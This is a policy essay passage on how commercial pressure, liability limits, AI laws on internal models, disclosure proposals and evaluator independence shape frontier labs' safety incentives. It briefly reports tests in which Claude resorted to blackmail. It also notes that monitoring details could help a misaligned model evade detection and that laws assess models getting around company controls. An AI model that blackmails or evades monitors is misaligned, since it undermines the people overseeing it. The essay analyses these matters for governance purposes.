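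Liability should close part of this gap by making a lab pay for harm to outsiders, but a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and halves a 0.1% annual chance of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. It saves the world $5 billion a year on average. A lab worth $965 billion, as investors valued Anthropic in May 2026, saves at most

$$0.0005\times 965\text{ billion}\approx 0.48\text{ billion}$$

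dollars a year, so the precaution doesn't pay for itself.

Revenue from other industries strengthens a lab's incentive to take the precaution, because a more valuable lab has more to lose. If the new businesses roughly doubled the lab's value, the precaution would about break even. This optimistically assumes that victims could prove what caused the harm and that courts would make the lab pay for all of it. Lawsuits also couldn't hold the lab liable for an accident that killed everyone.

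Insurance is supposed to cover losses that a company can't, and insurers often demand precautions in return. Anthropic's filing warns that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If so, nobody could pay for the worst accidents, and nobody would have a purely financial reason to spend enough on preventing them.

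Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. A share filing is meant to warn investors, so the omission is weak evidence of what Anthropic cares about. His proposal would still fill a gap, because no comparable document is written for the people who would bear most of the damage.

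Customers can also push a lab towards less safety. For example, they objected when Anthropic kept their data to look for misuse. A lab will find such objections harder to resist as it depends more on banks and drug companies.

### What it costs to stop

A lab that finds a serious fault may need to delay a release, withdraw a model, or stop training new ones. Each of these is harder once other businesses depend on the lab. If doctors use a model all day, withdrawing it interrupts their patients' care, so even a well-meaning lab will hesitate. The lab also has to keep paying for its computing during the delay.

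A pause costs much more in some industries than in others. If Anthropic lost 10% of its customers for a year because of a three-month delay, it would lose about $6.7 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue. The same delay reduces the value of a set of drug programs by only 4–5%, or about $500 million for programs worth $10 billion. A lab that made its money from drugs would therefore lose less from a pause than one that sells tokens, whose customers can leave the same day. For now, Anthropic is much closer to a lab that sells tokens.

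Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which added another pressure. According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, analysts may conclude that Anthropic is slow and too safe if OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot first.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that promise to balance profit against the public good. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter to illustrate the situation a public benefit charter is meant to avoid. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than advisers thought it was worth, its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner.

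The charter allows directors to be careful but does much less to require it, because the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

Ordinary investors also can't vote out Anthropic's leaders, given the powers of the trust and the founders. But they can sell their shares, which makes it harder for the company to raise money and to attract staff it pays partly in stock.

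Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, although its chief executive has written in favor of pacing frontier model development. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry.

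That position is partly reasonable, since a lab that slows down alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival. But it also means that how careful Anthropic is depends partly on its competitors. Anthropic did delay training a recent model to improve security, which is modest evidence that it will accept some disadvantage unilaterally.

### Which laws reach an unreleased model

Some legal duties begin only when a lab releases a model, while others cover models it uses internally. Kwon and Casper compared the main laws as they stood in January 2026.

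| Law | Begins at release | Reaches internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Detailed report on each model | General safety framework; reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Public transparency report | Published framework; confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Public transparency report | Published framework; confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 72 hours |

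The EU law covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which probably includes a lab's internal systems. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue the exemption shouldn't cover a model that speeds up work on commercial products. They also think most internal models would count as on the market once a lab builds them into a working system. Under that reading, labs should have to submit the detailed report too. But Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the general framework for models that never leave the lab.

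The California and New York laws explicitly mention internal use. A large developer must assess the risk that a model will get around the company's controls, and must review its assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a lab could argue that having a few hundred engineers test a model all day is still development.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger. RAISE has no such protection, but it requires large developers to register with the state, so officials at least know which companies to watch.

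The laws also work poorly for models that change constantly. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a lab assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but the lab decides whether any single change was big enough to report. The regulator gets a quarterly summary and has no independent way to check it.

A bill proposed in Congress would let officials demand a model's code and parameters. But they would first have to know that the model existed, and they would have few clues about a model that never leaves the lab. The bill's ban on deploying noncompliant models would apply only to models that leave the developer's custody.

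Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could compare a lab's account with its records, which readers of a quarterly summary can't do. How much this helps with unreleased models will depend on whether auditors look at internal use as closely as at products on sale. SB 315 and RAISE both take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers.

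Because the most detailed public duties begin at release, these laws reward a lab for keeping a model to itself, though probably only slightly. A transparency report costs very little compared with what a leading model earns, so few labs would give up sales to avoid writing one. The bigger problem is that labs withholding a model for other reasons also escape most public scrutiny.

### What labs could report

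Charnock and colleagues propose a list of what labs should disclose about the models they use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, producing training data, or running the lab's own systems. The list also covers models sold to the public, because a public model can be just as dangerous when it has access to the next model's training.

| Subject | Examples of what a lab could report |
|---|---|
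| Capabilities | Test scores; how the model differs from public ones; its share of the lab's internal computing for inference |
| Use | Which tasks it does; how long it works without a person steering it; how much of its work experts review |
| Safeguards | How the lab monitors it; whether anyone has tried to fool the monitors |
| Governance | Which uses are banned; roughly how many employees have access; what happens after a warning sign |

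The question about how long a model works without supervision is particularly useful. A model that works for 30 seconds between checks can do only limited damage before someone notices, while one that works for three days could change thousands of files. A lab could answer in one sentence without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

Other answers could be risky to disclose. If a lab reports that it has moved much of its computing to an internal model, rivals may suspect a breakthrough and rush to do the same. Details of where models work in the training process could reveal a valuable method to competitors. A description of the monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model that reads it, evade detection.

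Charnock and colleagues think labs can handle most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or auditors under confidentiality agreements. Labs could delay publishing some facts until they no longer matter commercially. Labs would update test scores after each major internal release or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

This seems workable, because labs already publish some of the information. Anthropic disclosed test results for Mythos Preview before any general release, and reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with the model on average. But staff productivity isn't the same as the pace of research, which Anthropic judged had not doubled. When disclosure is voluntary, a lab can report whichever number suits it, and standard questions would make that harder.

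Embarrassment is a harder problem than trade secrets. A lab may not want to admit, even to a regulator, that nobody reviews most of its model's code, and a summary won't help if the practice itself is worrying. Charnock and colleagues answer that labs benefit from finding such problems early. The lab as a whole does benefit, but the manager who has to approve the report may not.

### Safety research that stays inside

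Labs also withhold some of their safety research, often because a paper takes weeks to write and the result may be too minor to justify the time. Some methods are dangerous to publish, such as a new way to bypass a model's safeguards. Others improve a model's abilities as well as its safety, so publishing them would help competitors build stronger models.

Labs also have a less respectable reason to withhold safety findings, which is that a lab that publishes a fault in its own model may get worse press than one that never looked. In 2025 Anthropic described tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail, and many news articles attacked Claude for it. The same year, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had become cautious about papers that made its Gemini models look less safe than rivals'. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it had become much harder to publish a problem without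 a solution.

Entering other industries could make this worse. If banks will pay more for a model that never acts outside its instructions, a lab that knows how to build one has a commercial reason to keep the method secret. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that self-driving car companies kept crash data to themselves partly because they competed on safety. If a lab does the same with its method, its own model will behave better, but other labs will go on building powerful models without the method.

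There is little evidence that labs already withhold safety research on purpose. Anthropic staff have said that researchers are generally free to publish and that the company will publish safety work even when this hurts it commercially. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published important safety research. Hoarding a method isn't always profitable, because a good reputation helps a lab recruit and a secret method may soon be obsolete.

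If a lab publishes a safety result about a model that nobody else can use, outside researchers can't repeat the experiment or test whether the method works in other conditions. Labs could share sensitive results privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but outsiders can't easily judge how well this works because the forum's full information-sharing agreement isn't public.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

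Outside evaluators could make up for some of this secrecy if they were free to report what they found. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them. OpenAI said much the same a few days later.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both labs had privately sought a large say over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that the labs still wanted strict control on October 5, according to two people familiar with the talks. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

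The labs worried most about evaluators who would work inside their offices and might later take secrets to a competitor. One proposal would have lab employees accompany them. Another would stop evaluators from working at two labs at once, which would protect secrets but also prevent anyone from comparing how two labs handle the same danger.

Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators with a record of working with the company chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire reports. It normally removes confidential details, and evaluators are free to mention any large cuts.

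The fear of leaks is credible because followers seem to gain more from a leading lab's ideas than from its models' answers, and someone who watches a model being trained will learn many of those ideas. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gives similar reasons for removing passages from public risk reports, along with the danger that some details would help people misuse a model.

But a lab with the right to approve an entire report could remove embarrassing conclusions as well as secrets. OpenAI's approach is better in this respect, because readers who know that a lab made large cuts can at least ask why. Under a stronger rule, the lab could remove technical details but never the evaluator's overall judgment, and a third party would settle disputes about which is which.

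Evaluators also need to be financially independent of the lab. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to Accenture. Accenture also earns money by installing Claude for large companies, so a report that drove those companies away from Claude would hurt its business. As a lab enters more industries through such partners, it will be harder to find a large firm that has the right skills and no financial stake in the lab's success.
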